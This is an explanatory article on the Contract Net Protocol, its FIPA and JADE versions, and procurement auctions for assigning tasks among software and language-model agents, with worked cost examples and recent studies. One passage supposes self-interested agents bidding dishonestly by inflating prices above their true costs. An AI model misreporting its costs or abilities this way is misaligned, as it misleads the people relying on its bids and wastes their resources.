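# The Contract Net Protocol and Auctions for Assigning Tasks among AI Agents

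## The problem of assigning tasks when no one knows everything

The Contract Net Protocol is a procedure for dividing work among computer programs. One program announces a task, others reply with bids, and the announcer awards the task to the bidder it rates most suitable. Reid Smith specified the procedure in *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) for networks of processors that had to solve a problem together without a central controller. Auctions do a similar job under stricter rules, which set in advance how the winner and the payment are decided. Engineers have since applied both to robots and transport firms, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers tried them on language-model agents, programs in which a language model plans and uses tools to complete a task.

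### The assignment problem

Suppose an online shop needs two pieces of work on its software. The payment page has a fault that needs repair, and the checkout code has no automatic tests. Two language-model agents could take on either job. Agent A runs on a large model that is good at tracing faults. Agent B runs on a smaller, cheaper model and has a stock of ready-made test scripts. What each agent spends on computing depends on what it gets:

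| | Repair only | Tests only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | $4 | $5 | $9 |
| Agent B | $6 | $3 | $9 |

There are four possible assignments. Giving both tasks to A costs $9, and so does giving both to B. If B does the repair and A does the tests, the cost is $11. If A does the repair and B does the tests, it is $7. Anyone who has the table can find the cheapest assignment by adding up the costs of all four.

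The general version has the same ingredients, which Vidal, in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, lists on a single lecture slide: a set of tasks, a set of agents, and for each agent i a cost function cᵢ that gives the cost to that agent of doing any subset of the tasks. Write Sᵢ for the set of tasks that agent i receives, with every task going to exactly one agent. The problem is then to choose the sets so as to

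minimise c₁(S₁) + c₂(S₂) + … + cₙ(Sₙ).

Costs are defined for sets of tasks because jobs can interact. If A, having read the checkout code for the repair, could do both jobs for $6, then A should get both. With ten agents and twenty tasks, there are 10²⁰ possible assignments, and each agent's cost function has about a million entries, one for every set of tasks it might receive. Finding the best assignment can take a lot of computation, but someone who has all the cost functions needs no further information to do it.

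### Who lacks which information

In practice nobody gives the shop a table of costs. In Smith's terms, the manager is the agent that has a task to assign, and the contractor is the agent that wins the task and carries it out. A manager usually does not know what each candidate can do, how busy it is, or what the job would cost it. Workload alone can change which assignment is cheapest. If B already has a queue, so that any extra job delays work worth $5, the tests cost B $8 and the split that looked best costs $12. A could do everything for $9, but a manager relying on last week's costs would still choose the split.

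A manager might want to know many things about a candidate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) gives a long list, including the candidate's current load, its available computing power and budget, how full its context window is (the amount of text its model can take in at once), how long it expects to take, and which parts of its existing work it has passed on to others. Much of this changes by the minute, and the contractor decides some of it in private. *Diagon* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) describes an experimental market of 25 agents, spread over five language models and five kinds of skill, in which each agent keeps its skill files to itself. The contractor chooses how powerful a model to use for the work and pays for it. The agent that posted the task sees a price and a written proposal, and could not work out the contractor's costs even if it knew which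 model had written the bid.

Agents do not know what other tasks are on offer. Suppose B is idle, hears only about the repair, and takes it for $6. An hour later the tests come up, and they go to A because B is busy. Both agents chose sensibly given what they knew, but the shop ended up with the $11 assignment, the worst of the four.

And nobody knows for certain whether an attempt will succeed. Suppose B's tests are usable only half the time, the manager can tell good ones from bad at no cost, and it keeps paying for attempts until it has a good set. Then B's $3 job costs an average of $6 per success, which is the cost divided by the probability of success. A is cheaper at $5 if it never fails at this job. Unlike the other two gaps, this one cannot be closed by communication, because a bid can include an estimate of the chance of success but not an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

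### The connection problem

Smith used the name "connection problem" for the practical question of how nodes with tasks to execute can find the most appropriate idle nodes to execute them. (Smith's 1980 term "node" means a processor in the network and can be read here as "agent".) Smith divided the problem into resource allocation, which means balancing the load so that no processor is idle while others have a queue, and focus, which means picking the tasks worth doing and the right program for each. Focus mattered because the problems Smith had in mind, such as searching for a solution among many candidates, generate many tasks that don't lead to a solution.

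Just as a manager needs to find a suitable agent for its task, an idle agent needs to find a suitable task. Smith proposed letting both sides search at once and match by mutual selection. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) describes a group of human experts working on a large job. When one of them meets a subtask outside their expertise and doesn't know who could help, they describe it to the whole group. Those who are free and competent volunteer and mention any relevant skills, and the first expert chooses among them. No expert is permanently in charge, and likewise an agent can be the manager of one task and a contractor for another, often at the same time.

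A bid is an agent's offer to do a task, and it can state a price, the agent's relevant abilities, or both. In the Distributed Computing System, an earlier scheme that Smith cites, a bid was a measure of how much spare memory a machine had. Smith objected that memory is only one of the things that can matter, so the manager should be able to ask for whatever information suits the task, which need not include a price. Vidal notes that the standard protocol does not specify how much an agent should bid, and an auction adds rules for this. The usual auction for assigning tasks is a procurement auction, in which a buyer wants work done and the bidders are sellers, so low bids tend to win.

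### Why not compute the answer in one place?

An alternative is to collect the information centrally and do the sums there. Economists argued about this long before computer scientists did. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, opposed central planning of whole economies. Hayek granted that if someone had all the relevant information, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", like the four sums above. But no one has all of it, because it is scattered among many people in pieces that often contradict each other. Much of it is knowledge of a particular time and place, such as that a machine is standing half idle or that somebody has a skill others could use better. Statistics sent to a central office lose this knowledge because compiling them lumps together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek wanted to leave decisions to people on the spot, who could learn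 what they needed about the rest of the economy from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that it costs more, not which mine closed.

Davis and Smith reached a similar position from engineering. Machines can compute faster than they can send the results over a distance, so keeping every node informed of everything would overload the network. A single node that directs all the others could become a bottleneck, and if it fails, the whole system stops. They acknowledged that without one, nodes have only local views, and nobody can guarantee that the group will behave like a team. The bandwidth argument is somewhat weaker for agents in the same data centre than for sensors scattered over a landscape.

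*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (Wellman, 1993) presents market-oriented programming, in which the designer describes a planning problem as an artificial economy, with programs as its producers and consumers, and lets the system find the prices at which supply equals demand. Wellman's program WALRAS runs one auction per good. Each agent sends the auction a curve showing how much it would buy or sell at every price. The auction computes the price that clears the market, and agents revise their bids for other goods in response, until nothing changes. Agents keep their cost and preference functions private, partly so that the economy can include agents the designer does not control.

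Wellman showed that this process converges if a rise in the price of one good never reduces demand for another. Goods that people use together violate this condition, and tasks that take less work when done together can too. Market methods of this kind also suit interchangeable resources that come in quantities, such as transport capacity or processor time, whereas the payment-page repair goes entirely to one agent. Task assignment therefore takes from Wellman mostly the general idea that agents can coordinate through bids without revealing all the information behind them.

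Most systems built on language models use a single controller to assign tasks, an arrangement that Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) describe as dominant today in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*. The simplest controller is a router, which assigns each task to a model or agent without asking for bids. *History Matters* (2026), a paper on delegation between agents, describes the models behind a router as passive because the controller selects them without asking whether they accept. An orchestrator also divides the job into parts and combines the results, and is often a language model itself. *Uno-Orchestra* (2026) presents a system in which one model splits the task and, in the same output, specifies the model and type of operation for each part.

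A central controller can keep records of which agents did well at which tasks, and some routers learn from data which queries need the stronger and more expensive model. Hayek's argument therefore does not automatically apply to AI agents. People cannot put everything they know into a database, but the operator of a program can often read its logs, test it many times, or run a copy. Bidding is worth using only if it provides information that the controller's records lack.

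### Five premises

The case for bidding comes down to five claims, all of which have to hold at least roughly:

1. The agents hold information that the manager lacks.
2. That information is accurate.
3. The agents report it honestly.
4. Exchanging it costs less than the better assignment saves.
5. The winner delivers the work.

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) gives a small model for working out how much private information is worth. A buyer has one task and two possible agents, one cheap and one expensive, and each agent privately learns whether it can do the task. The buyer pays only for success, so an agent that knows it would fail does not bid, and the cheapest capable agent wins. As an illustration, say the task is worth $10 and the agents cost $1 and $4. There is a 10% chance that only the cheap agent can do the task, a 30% chance that only the expensive one can, a 40% chance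 that both can and a 20% chance that neither can. Always using the cheap agent yields $4 on average after costs. Always using the expensive one yields $3, and so does running both at once. Bidding yields $6.30, because the buyer never pays for an attempt that would fail or for a second agent it does not need.

That result assumes that agents know their own abilities perfectly. Fradkin and Krishnan point out that a weaker signal would be enough if it gave the buyer new information, and that bidding adds little if an agent's self-assessment is only a noisy version of what the buyer already knows. They also consider the objection that there are few leading models and anyone can test them. They answer that even a well-known model's success on a particular task is hard to predict, and that an agent also has tools, data and settings that its operator may not disclose. The second point seems stronger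 to me than the first, since a buyer with enough test results could learn to predict success about as well as the agent can.

On 50 real software-repair tasks that six models had all attempted, Fradkin and Krishnan found that the best single model solved 37, while a perfect chooser that always picked a model able to do the task, whenever there was one, would have solved 42. Better assignment could therefore have added at most five tasks, and part of that gain may be luck, because choosing after seeing the results also counts chance successes.

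An agent can report its workload accurately by checking its queue, but it has to predict its chance of success, which is harder to get right. Gemp and colleagues consider off-the-shelf language models too inaccurate at estimating their own success and costs to choose their own bids, so they train a small separate network for each agent that sets the bids.

Davis and Smith did not have to worry about honesty because they assumed benevolent nodes, built from scratch to serve one purpose. Agents with different owners may bid dishonestly. If the winner receives the price it bids, A has a reason to ask for more than the $4 the repair costs it. A bid of $5.90 still beats B's honest $6, so A gets the repair and the shop merely overpays. But A does not know B's cost. If it guesses wrong and bids $6.50, B gets the repair, and work that could have cost $4 costs $6.

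Reading announcements and writing proposals takes computation. In the shop's case, perfect information saves $2 compared with giving A both jobs, so an auction that costs more than $2 to run is a waste. Davis and Smith concluded that tasks should be large enough to justify the overhead of distributing them, and gave simple arithmetic as an example of work too small to hand out. Tomašev and colleagues reach the same conclusion for today's agents, which they say should skip the negotiation and have a task done directly when it falls below a "complexity floor".

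At delivery, a contractor may hand over poor work, or a manager may refuse to pay for good work. In the *Diagon* market, the agent that posted the task has to judge the result without seeing its true benchmark score. The rules guarantee the contractor half of the winning bid, and the poster decides how much of the other half to pay.

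## How the Contract Net Protocol works

### Origins

Computers were bidding for work several years before Smith wrote the protocol. In the early 1970s, a group under David Farber at the University of California, Irvine, connected minicomputers in a ring to form the Distributed Computing System. A user's request for a job went round the ring as a coded message, and each machine could "bid" on it (Business Week, 1973). *Experience with the Distributed Computer System (DCS)* (Mockapetris and Farber, 1978) describes the system at a later stage, when it consisted of three identical minicomputers running a timesharing service. They had so little memory that the system tried to make two users of the same text editor share one copy of its code. The machines differed mainly in how full they were, so it made sense for a bid to state only spare memory.

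That description of the bids is Smith's. Auerbach (2020), in *Dave Farber's DCS*, a message to an internet history mailing list, recalls machines that answered a request, such as one for file storage, with a cost. Smith's version is probably more reliable, because Smith cited the project's own papers from 1972 and 1973, while Auerbach, who knew one of the students who had worked on the system, was writing more than forty years later. The accounts may also differ because the scheme changed over time.

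*The Contract Net* (Smith, 1977) introduced the scheme on a single page of conference proceedings. The full specification followed in 1980, and in 1981 Davis and Smith published a longer account of the reasoning behind it. Smith called the contract net a "high-level" protocol because it was meant to specify what kinds of information machines should exchange to divide up a problem. Low-level protocols, such as those of the ARPANET (the forerunner of the internet), get bits from one machine to another intact, whatever the bits mean. The experiments ran on CNET, a program that simulated a network of processors on one computer.

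### What Smith meant by negotiation

Smith described task assignment as a form of negotiation, which he said has four features. It is local, with no central controller. Information flows in both directions. Each party evaluates that information from its own point of view. The parties reach agreement by mutual selection, meaning that the contractor picks the task and the manager picks the contractor.

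Davis and Smith contrasted mutual selection with the usual ways programs hand work to each other. In a subroutine call, the programmer decides beforehand which routine will do the work, so neither side has any choice when the program runs. Some AI languages of the 1970s let the calling program choose among several routines that matched its request, but the routines had no choice. With a shared list of open tasks, idle workers choose which tasks to take, and whoever posted a task must accept whichever worker takes it. In a contract net, both sides choose, and either can wait if nothing on offer is good enough.

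The word "negotiation" slightly overstates what happens, because the agents don't bargain. The manager sends one message, each interested agent sends one back, and the manager decides who does the task. Only that choice is open, since the manager has already settled what the task is. Davis and Smith said they were looking into a version in which the agents would also negotiate the content of the task.

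### One contract from start to finish

Suppose a processor is analysing a signal and needs its Fourier transform, a calculation that breaks the signal down into frequencies. It doesn't have the hardware to do this quickly, so it becomes the manager of a task and sends out a task announcement. The announcement has four main slots, which Davis and Smith filled in as follows:

| Slot | Purpose | Example |
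|---|---|---|
| Eligibility specification | Conditions an agent must meet in order to bid | Must have a Fourier-transform unit |
| Task abstraction | Short description that lets agents compare this task with others | Fourier transform of 1,024 points; name and position of the manager |
| Bid specification | The information that the manager wants in a bid | Estimated completion time |
| Expiration time | Deadline for bids | 16:45 on 29 November 1980 |

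The eligibility specification rules out bids that the manager would certainly reject. The task abstraction leaves out the signal itself because only the winner will need it. The bid specification makes bids comparable and keeps them short, since bidders can leave out abilities irrelevant to the task.

An agent that receives the announcement first checks whether it is eligible. If so, it adds the task to its list of open announcements for that type of task, which it ranks by its own criteria. Smith considered letting managers give each task a priority number but thought this inadequate in general, because it would assume that all agents agree on which tasks matter and that importance can be measured on a single scale.

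The agent can do this ranking while it works on another task, but in CNET it can bid only once it is idle. It then gets a chance to bid whenever a new announcement arrives or one on its list reaches its deadline. Each time, it either submits a single bid or waits for a better task. If it waits, the manager may give the task to another agent. For this reason, a CNET agent choosing between tasks of different types picks the one announced most recently.

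A bid describes the agent's relevant abilities in the form that the manager asked for. It can also list things the agent would need if it won. For example, an agent with a suitable processor but no Fourier-transform program could ask for the program, and the manager would send it with the award. An agent can't ask for hardware, because it can't be sent in a message, or for anything that the eligibility specification said it must already have. Bids are binding, so the agent has to do the work if the manager accepts.

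The manager ranks bids as they come in. If one meets the manager's standard, it can award the task without waiting for the deadline. Smith expected this to make negotiations shorter on average than they had been in the Irvine system. However, the manager may miss a better bid that arrives later. Suppose the online shop from the earlier example will accept any offer under $7 to repair its payment page. If Agent B's $6 bid arrives first, B gets the job, and A's $4 bid comes too late. The shop pays $2 more, but the repair starts sooner.

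At the deadline, a manager that has not yet made an award can give the task to the best bidder or announce it again, either immediately or after a wait. If there were no bids, the next step depends on why, so Smith let the manager demand an immediate answer from agents that would otherwise not have responded. They could reply that they were busy, that they were ineligible, or that they had ranked the task too low. The manager can try again later if every agent is busy, but should loosen its requirements if none is eligible. It can also do the task itself when it has time.

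The award message contains the data needed to start work and anything else the winner asked for. The manager doesn't notify unsuccessful bidders, one of several choices Smith made to reduce the number of messages. The new contractor puts the task in its queue and carries it out, possibly subcontracting parts of it to other agents. When it finishes, it sends the manager a final report with the result. A manager can also ask for interim reports. The contractor then produces one result, reports it, and pauses until the manager asks for the next. This is useful when the manager wants one good answer but can't predict how many it will need to examine. The manager can end the contract at any time with a termination message, and the contractor then stops work on the task and any subcontracts.

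Each of these decisions is local, and good local decisions don't always add up to the best overall assignment. Davis and Smith gave an example with two managers and two bidders, where the managers rate the bids on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Bidder X | Bidder Y |
|---|---|---|
| Manager A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Manager B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Both managers prefer X. The ratings add up to 1.1 if A gets X and B gets Y, but 1.6 if A gets Y and B gets X. A cannot know that its second choice is nearly as good as its first while B's is useless unless the managers compare ratings before every award, and Davis and Smith wanted to avoid that much communication. They reported that imperfect matching had not seriously hurt performance in their "small set of experiments" so far. They gave no figures, so this is weak evidence, and the loss will depend on how often several managers compete for the same scarce agent.

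### The distributed-sensing example

The protocol's main worked example is a simulated network that tracks vehicles over a wide area, as in air or ship traffic control. Some nodes have sensors but little computing power, while others have computing power but no sensors. One node, the monitor, must end up with a map of all the traffic.

In Davis and Smith's version, the network organises itself from the top down. The monitor knows which nodes could take charge of an area, but not where they are. It sends them an announcement whose bid specification requires their positions, and uses the bids to divide the territory among the nodes it selects as area contractors. Each area contractor then looks for nodes to assemble related signals into groups, and those nodes look for sensor nodes to supply the signals. Once the network is running, the data go the other way, from signals to groups of signals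 to vehicles to area maps, and finally to the monitor.

Smith chose the bottom step, where managers recruit sensors, to work through message by message. Node 25 announces a signal task. Bidders must have a sensor and be in Area A. A bid should state the node's position and the name and type of each of its sensors, because managers look for several types of sensor, well spread over their area. The announcement also gives node 25's position, because sensor nodes favor nearby managers to reduce the risk of communication problems.

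Sensor node 42 receives announcements from several managers and ranks the managers by distance. It waits until just before the nearest manager's deadline, in case a closer one sends an announcement, and then sends node 25 a bid. The bid lists two type S sensors, S1 and S2, and one type T sensor, T1. Node 25 considers all the bids together, selects a set of nodes that covers the area, and sends node 42 an award that names only S1 and S2.

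The bids contain no prices, and no money changes hands. The manager can't score each bid separately, because a sensor's value depends on which others the manager has already chosen. A second sensor right beside the first, for example, adds little. Neither the managers nor the sensors could have made the match well alone. Managers choosing without the sensors' help might have picked nodes that are hard to reach. If sensors had attached themselves to the nearest manager, they might have left it with ten of the same type in one corner.

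Other tasks in the same network need much less deliberation. To locate a vehicle, a node only has to do a simple triangulation from several sensor readings, so the manager gives that task to the first bidder.

Davis and Smith pointed out that the same start-up procedure works for very different numbers and positions of nodes, because it does not refer to either. This is useful when hardware is likely to fail or nobody knows in advance what will be available. They also admitted choosing the example's assumptions, some of them untypical, to display as many features of the protocol as possible. The simulation took the low-level signal processing for granted, and they did not compare the results with those of a centrally planned network. The example is good evidence that agents with different preferences can use the protocol to organise themselves, but it does not show whether they do so better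 than a planner would.

### What the designer still has to supply

The protocol specifies which messages agents send and what kind of information goes in each slot, but not how an agent should work out a bid or how a manager should compare bids. Smith called filling in the slots for a particular problem "the difficult task of the user".

In CNET, the user did this by writing a set of procedures for each type of task, including procedures to rank announcements, decide whether to bid, rank bids, and decide what to do at the deadline. CNET had crude defaults for most of these, but none for deciding whether to bid. By default, an agent ranked the newest announcement highest. A manager preferred the bidder that asked for the least additional information and broke ties in favor of the first to bid, so a slow agent that already had everything it needed would beat a fast one that was missing a file.

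This gap can change which bid wins. Suppose the shop's announcement asks for a price and a completion time. A offers to repair the payment page for $6 within an hour, and B offers to do it for $4 within three hours. If every hour of delay costs the shop $0.50, A's offer comes to $6.50 in total and B's to $5.50, so B should win. If an hour costs $2, the totals are $8 and $10, and A should win. The messages are identical in both cases, so the right choice depends on the hourly cost of delay, which the shop's designer has to supply. A real bid may have five or six attributes to weigh in this way.

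The bidder has a similar problem, because B's price could cover only the computing that the job needs or also the cost of delaying the work already in B's queue. A bidder that leaves out the cost of delay will tend to win jobs it should have left to others. Later researchers addressed this by having agents bid their marginal cost, which is the extra cost of adding a task to those they already have.

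### The FIPA standard and its implementation in JADE

By the late 1990s many groups were building agents, and the agents of one group could not necessarily talk to those of another. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, an association of companies and universities registered in Geneva, published standards to fix this. FIPA (2002) includes a version of the contract net, which the foundation describes as a minor modification of the original. It calls the manager the "initiator" and the other agents "participants". Its messages correspond to Smith's roughly as follows:

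| FIPA message | Sender | Content | Counterpart in Smith's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for proposals | Manager | The task, any conditions, and a deadline for replies | Task announcement |
| Refuse | Candidate | Declines to make an offer | Usually silence |
| Propose | Candidate | Offers to do the task and states terms, such as price or completion time | Bid |
| Accept proposal | Manager | Gives the task to this bidder | Award |
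| Reject proposal | Manager | Turns the offer down | None |
| Inform | Contractor | Reports that the task is done, with or without details of the result | Final report |
| Failure | Contractor | Reports that it could not complete the task | No separate message |

Suppose a manager sends a call to ten agents. Three refuse, five make proposals, and two don't answer. A deadline keeps the manager from waiting forever for those two, and it automatically rejects any proposal that arrives later. When the deadline passes, the manager evaluates the five proposals and can accept one, several or none. If it accepts one, it sends rejections to the other four bidders so they know they are free to commit themselves elsewhere. Smith had considered informing the losers but decided that it would require too many messages.

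Every message must contain a conversation identifier, a unique label that the manager assigns at the start. An agent taking part in six negotiations at once needs this label to tell which call an acceptance refers to. In Smith's sensing example, the contract number 22-3-1 served the same purpose. FIPA added two messages that an agent can send at any point. A candidate or manager that can't interpret a message can reply "not understood", and a manager that no longer wants to continue can cancel. FIPA said that the standard does not deal with complications such as nested negotiations or the effects of cancelling.

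FIPA also did not specify how to choose among proposals. It assumed that the manager wants to optimise some function, commonly a price, but possibly the earliest completion time or a fair distribution of tasks. Like Smith, it left the function to the designer.

In the basic version, each candidate gets one chance to make an offer. The Iterated Contract Net, part of the same set of standards, allows several rounds. After receiving the proposals, the manager can make its decision or send a revised call to some of the bidders and reject the rest. The process ends when the manager accepts at least one proposal, when it rejects them all without issuing a new call, or when every candidate refuses to bid.

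For instance, suppose the shop first asks for a repair by the end of the day and gets three offers: $4 from A, $6 from B and $15 from a third agent, C. It then learns that a sale starts at noon, so it rejects C and sends A and B a revised call with noon as the deadline. A has other work in the morning and raises its price to $9. B stays at $6 and gets the job. With a single round, A would have won the job with a deadline too late for the shop. Repeated rounds have a drawback when agents are self-interested, because a bidder that expects another round has a reason not to make its best offer in this one.

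JADE, a Java framework for building agents, has a ready-made component for the manager's side called *ContractNetInitiator*, so programmers did not have to write all this message handling from scratch. The component sends the calls, tracks who has replied, watches the deadline, and passes each type of message to a method (a named piece of code) that the programmer can replace. Programmers can evaluate proposals in either of two methods. One runs each time a proposal arrives, and can accept that proposal and ignore all later replies, much like Smith's early award. The other runs once, when all the replies are in or the deadline has passed, and receives the replies as a list. From inside this second method, the programmer can start a new round with a single command, which turns the basic protocol into the iterated one.

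By default, all of these methods do nothing. A manager program that used the component unchanged would send out its call and collect the proposals, but it would not award the task. After more than twenty years of development, designers could use a ready-made message exchange but still had to write their own rule for choosing among proposals.

### How it differs from auctions and load balancing

The contract net resembles an auction, and people often describe it as one. In both, somebody invites offers, several agents respond, and one of them gets the job. In a sealed-bid auction, bidders name their prices without seeing each other's, and fixed rules choose the winner and set the payment. If A bids $4 for the repair and B bids $6, the rules determine whether A receives $4 or some other sum, such as B's $6. But Smith's protocol has no payment rule, and the sensing network involved no payments.

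Bids in a contract net can describe many things, such as speed and price, and the manager doesn't have to reveal how it ranks them. The manager can award the task early, to several bidders, or to none. This flexibility is convenient for the manager but makes it hard to say how a self-interested agent should bid. An agent that doesn't know whether the manager cares more about speed or price can't calculate its best offer, and nobody can prove that bidding honestly is in its interest.

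A designer can easily turn the contract net into an auction for assigning tasks. The bid specification asks only for a price, the manager waits for the deadline and must accept the lowest bid, and an added rule sets the payment. The messages stay the same, but the designer fixes the award rule in advance.

A contract net also does more than balance the load between machines, which was nearly all the Irvine scheme did with its bids of spare memory. One number per machine is enough if any machine can do any job equally well, but not in the sensing network, where the least busy processor is useless if it has no sensor. CNET handled load balancing by letting only idle agents bid.

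A contract net can also delay a task that a load balancer would assign immediately. Suppose A, which is good at tracing faults, will be busy for another ten minutes, while B is idle but would probably take hours to do the repair. A load balancer would send the repair to B, but a contract-net manager can reject B's bid as inadequate and announce the task again when A is free. Smith contrasted this with the traditional view of task allocation, which selects the most appropriate node available at the time.

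### Suitable problems

Smith thought the protocol best suited to problems that break down into a hierarchy of tasks, or that involve data at several levels of abstraction. Search is the standard example of a task hierarchy. Smith's *Applications of the Contract Net Framework* (1980) points out that a search creates many relatively independent subtasks, which different processors can work on at the same time. One of the test problems in CNET was to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A manager could divide this into eight tasks, one for each position of the queen in the first row, and the contractors would not need to communicate with each other while they worked. Interpreting audio or video signals involves data at several levels of abstraction, and the model example is the sensing network, which progresses from signals to vehicles to maps.

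In all these problems, a contractor can take its task away, work on it alone and return with an answer. Davis and Smith called this task-sharing, and distinguished it from result-sharing, in which agents help each other by exchanging partial results as they go. Result-sharing is useful when each agent's data are unreliable or ambiguous on their own. For example, someone interpreting one corner of a line drawing may not be able to tell whether an edge belongs to an object or to its shadow until a neighbouring corner has been worked out. The contract net had messages for passing such information, but Davis and Smith said that they had not yet studied result-sharing adequately.

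They also thought that the full negotiation is useful mainly when the choice of agent matters a good deal and the manager can't identify the right one in advance. If the manager can identify that agent, it can award the task directly and skip the bidding. Where careful selection is unimportant, they still saw some use for the protocol as a way to distribute control among many machines.

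## What the protocol assumes about language and communication

Smith designed the contract net for a network in which every node can send a message to every other, and a lower-level protocol delivers those messages reliably. The nodes also share one language for describing tasks and abilities, their clocks agree, and the tasks are large compared with the messages about them. Real networks often lack one or more of these properties, and the manager then sometimes gets a worse contractor or none at all.

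### Which failures matter

Clock errors do little harm. An agent whose clock runs slow may bid after the deadline, which Smith called "not catastrophic" because the worst result is a poorer choice of contractor. The FIPA version, however, automatically rejects late proposals. An agent with a slow clock could lose every task it bids for at the last moment, but the manager would still have the other bids.

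Patchy connections have a similar effect. A manager that can reach only half the agents chooses from that half, and no single node's failure would stop all negotiation.

The harm from a lost message depends on which message it is. If an announcement or a bid is lost, the manager has one fewer bidder. If the award is lost, the manager believes that someone is doing the work, while the winner keeps waiting. Smith's managers don't notify unsuccessful bidders, so the winner can't tell whether the award was lost or another bidder was chosen. Under FIPA's rules, every bidder should get an acceptance or a rejection, so receiving neither is a sign that something went wrong. Smith relied on the lower-level protocol to prevent such losses. If a contractor fails, its manager can announce the task again, but the manager has to decide how long to wait for a report before doing so.

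Without a common language, the protocol can fail to assign a task. Messages in CNET, Smith's simulator, describe everything as objects with attributes and values. The system supplies general words such as TASK and NAME, and the user adds words for the problem at hand, such as SENSOR. A node that doesn't know the word SENSOR can't tell whether it is eligible for a task that requires a sensor. If no node knows the word, the manager gets no bids, however often it repeats the announcement. As a partial remedy, Smith let nodes ask for the template for an unfamiliar type of task, which is the set of procedures for handling tasks of that type, but a node must understand the basic grammar to ask.

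The problem may be worse when agents know the same word but use it differently. Suppose the online shop asks for completion times, and A answers "2", meaning hours, while B answers "90", meaning minutes. The shop wrongly concludes that A is faster and gives it the repair. Nothing in the exchange reveals the mistake, because both bids have the right form.

### Counting the messages

The last assumption, that tasks are large, matters because negotiation can take many messages. Under FIPA's rules, a manager that calls n agents sends n calls. If they all make proposals, it receives n proposals and sends n acceptances or rejections. The winner then reports its result, which makes 3n + 1 messages for one task. Agents that refuse need no further reply, so if only j of the n agents make proposals, the total falls to 2n + j + 1.

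| Agents called | Proposals | Messages per task | Messages for 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 301 | 301,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 211 | 211,000 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 | 16,000 |

Smith's original version needs fewer messages on a broadcast channel, where one announcement reaches every node. If ten idle nodes bid, a task takes one announcement, ten bids, one award and one report, or 13 messages in all.

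Calling five agents instead of 100 removes about 95% of the traffic, but the manager may miss the agents it needs. If ten of the 100 agents can do the job and the manager calls five at random, there is a 58% chance that none of the five can do it. With 20 random calls, the chance of missing all ten falls to about 10%. A short list therefore works well if most agents can do the task or the manager has some information about which ones can.

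### Smith's remedies

A manager can send its announcement to a selected group or a single node, which Smith called focused addressing. The manager usually has to guess which nodes to include, for instance from the answers to earlier announcements. Focused addressing saves little on a broadcast channel, because the other nodes still receive the message and read its address before ignoring the rest. When the manager contacts each agent over a separate connection, as on the internet, leaving out one agent saves up to three messages under FIPA's rules.

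A manager that knows which node it wants can skip the bidding and send a directed contract. The node accepts or refuses, and a refusal includes a reason, such as being ineligible or lacking the template. A successful directed contract takes three messages, including the final report. If the node refuses, a CNET manager by default announces the task in the usual way. With both methods, the manager's knowledge can go out of date. If the shop sends every repair to A, it won't find out that B has since become better at them.

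If no node answers an announcement, the manager can request the immediate replies described earlier, which Smith called immediate-response bids. These replies add messages, so the manager can request only some of them, such as those from nodes that are eligible but busy.

When the whole network is busy, most announcements go unanswered and clog the channel. Idle nodes are then scarcer than tasks, so Smith let idle nodes advertise themselves. An idle node sends a node-available message that describes its abilities, the kind of task it will accept, and when the offer expires. A manager with a waiting task checks whether the task and the node suit each other and, if so, sends a directed contract. If several of its tasks fit, a CNET manager picks the oldest, which is the least likely to find a contractor through an announcement. When a new task arrives and several idle nodes fit it, the manager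 picks the node with the newest offer, because that node is the least likely to have found work already. Nodes switch between announcing tasks and advertising themselves based on the results of their own recent announcements. Smith described this switching rule as rudimentary.

### When thousands of managers want the same contractor

Even when every message arrives, a bid can be out of date by the time the manager acts on it. Smith's nodes may have bids outstanding with several managers at once, and because bids are binding, a node must accept every task it wins, even if it wins several. It then works through them in order. Smith considered letting nodes refuse awards, but this would require at least one more message per contract. Limiting each node to one outstanding bid would leave nodes idle while they waited to learn whether they had won.

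Sugawara, Kurihara and colleagues (2008), in *Adaptive Manager-side Control Policy in Contract Net Protocol for Massively Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this problem in a simulation with 10,000 managers and 500 contractors. Messages took between 1 and 14 time steps to arrive, depending on distance. All tasks were the same size, and contractors needed between 20 and 100 steps to complete one. Together the contractors could handle about 9.9 tasks per step. A manager announced each task to 20 contractors chosen at random. Each contractor replied with the time it expected to need, counting the work already in its queue but not tasks it had bid for and might not win.

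The manager would normally choose the lowest bid, but Sugawara and colleagues let it choose at random, with lower bids more likely to win. If bidder i promises to finish in bᵢ steps, its chance of winning is proportional to 1/bᵢᵏ. With k = 0 all bidders have the same chance, and as k grows the lowest bid becomes almost certain to win. For bids of 20 and 40 steps, the faster contractor's chance of winning is 8/9 with k = 3 and 64/65 with k = 6.

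This randomness shortened the average completion time by up to about 30% at medium loads. Managers that always take the lowest bid tend to pick the same few fast contractors at once, whose queues then grow longer than they estimated in their bids. Spreading the awards a little puts slower contractors to use. Below three tasks per step, taking the lowest bid worked better, presumably because managers seldom chose the same contractor at once. It also worked better above ten tasks per step, where the load exceeded the contractors' capacity. In between, the best value of k varied with the load.

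A manager on an open network can't observe the total load, so Sugawara and colleagues had contractors include their queue lengths in their bids. Each manager then set k from the average queue length. This worked slightly better than setting k from the true total load, perhaps because local averages reflect local crowding. They had tuned the thresholds in the same simulated environment, so another network would need its own thresholds. The group's earlier experiments also support short call lists. When the group varied the number of contractors called from 5 to 50, small numbers reduced efficiency only when the load was extremely low.

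### Free text in place of a fixed vocabulary

Language-model agents loosen the requirement for a common language. The shop can write "the payment page rejects some valid cards; find out why and fix it", and an agent can work out which skills the task needs without a designer defining the words in advance. The older standards for agent communication relied on formal vocabularies built by hand, which *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes as hard to scale and to connect to web services.

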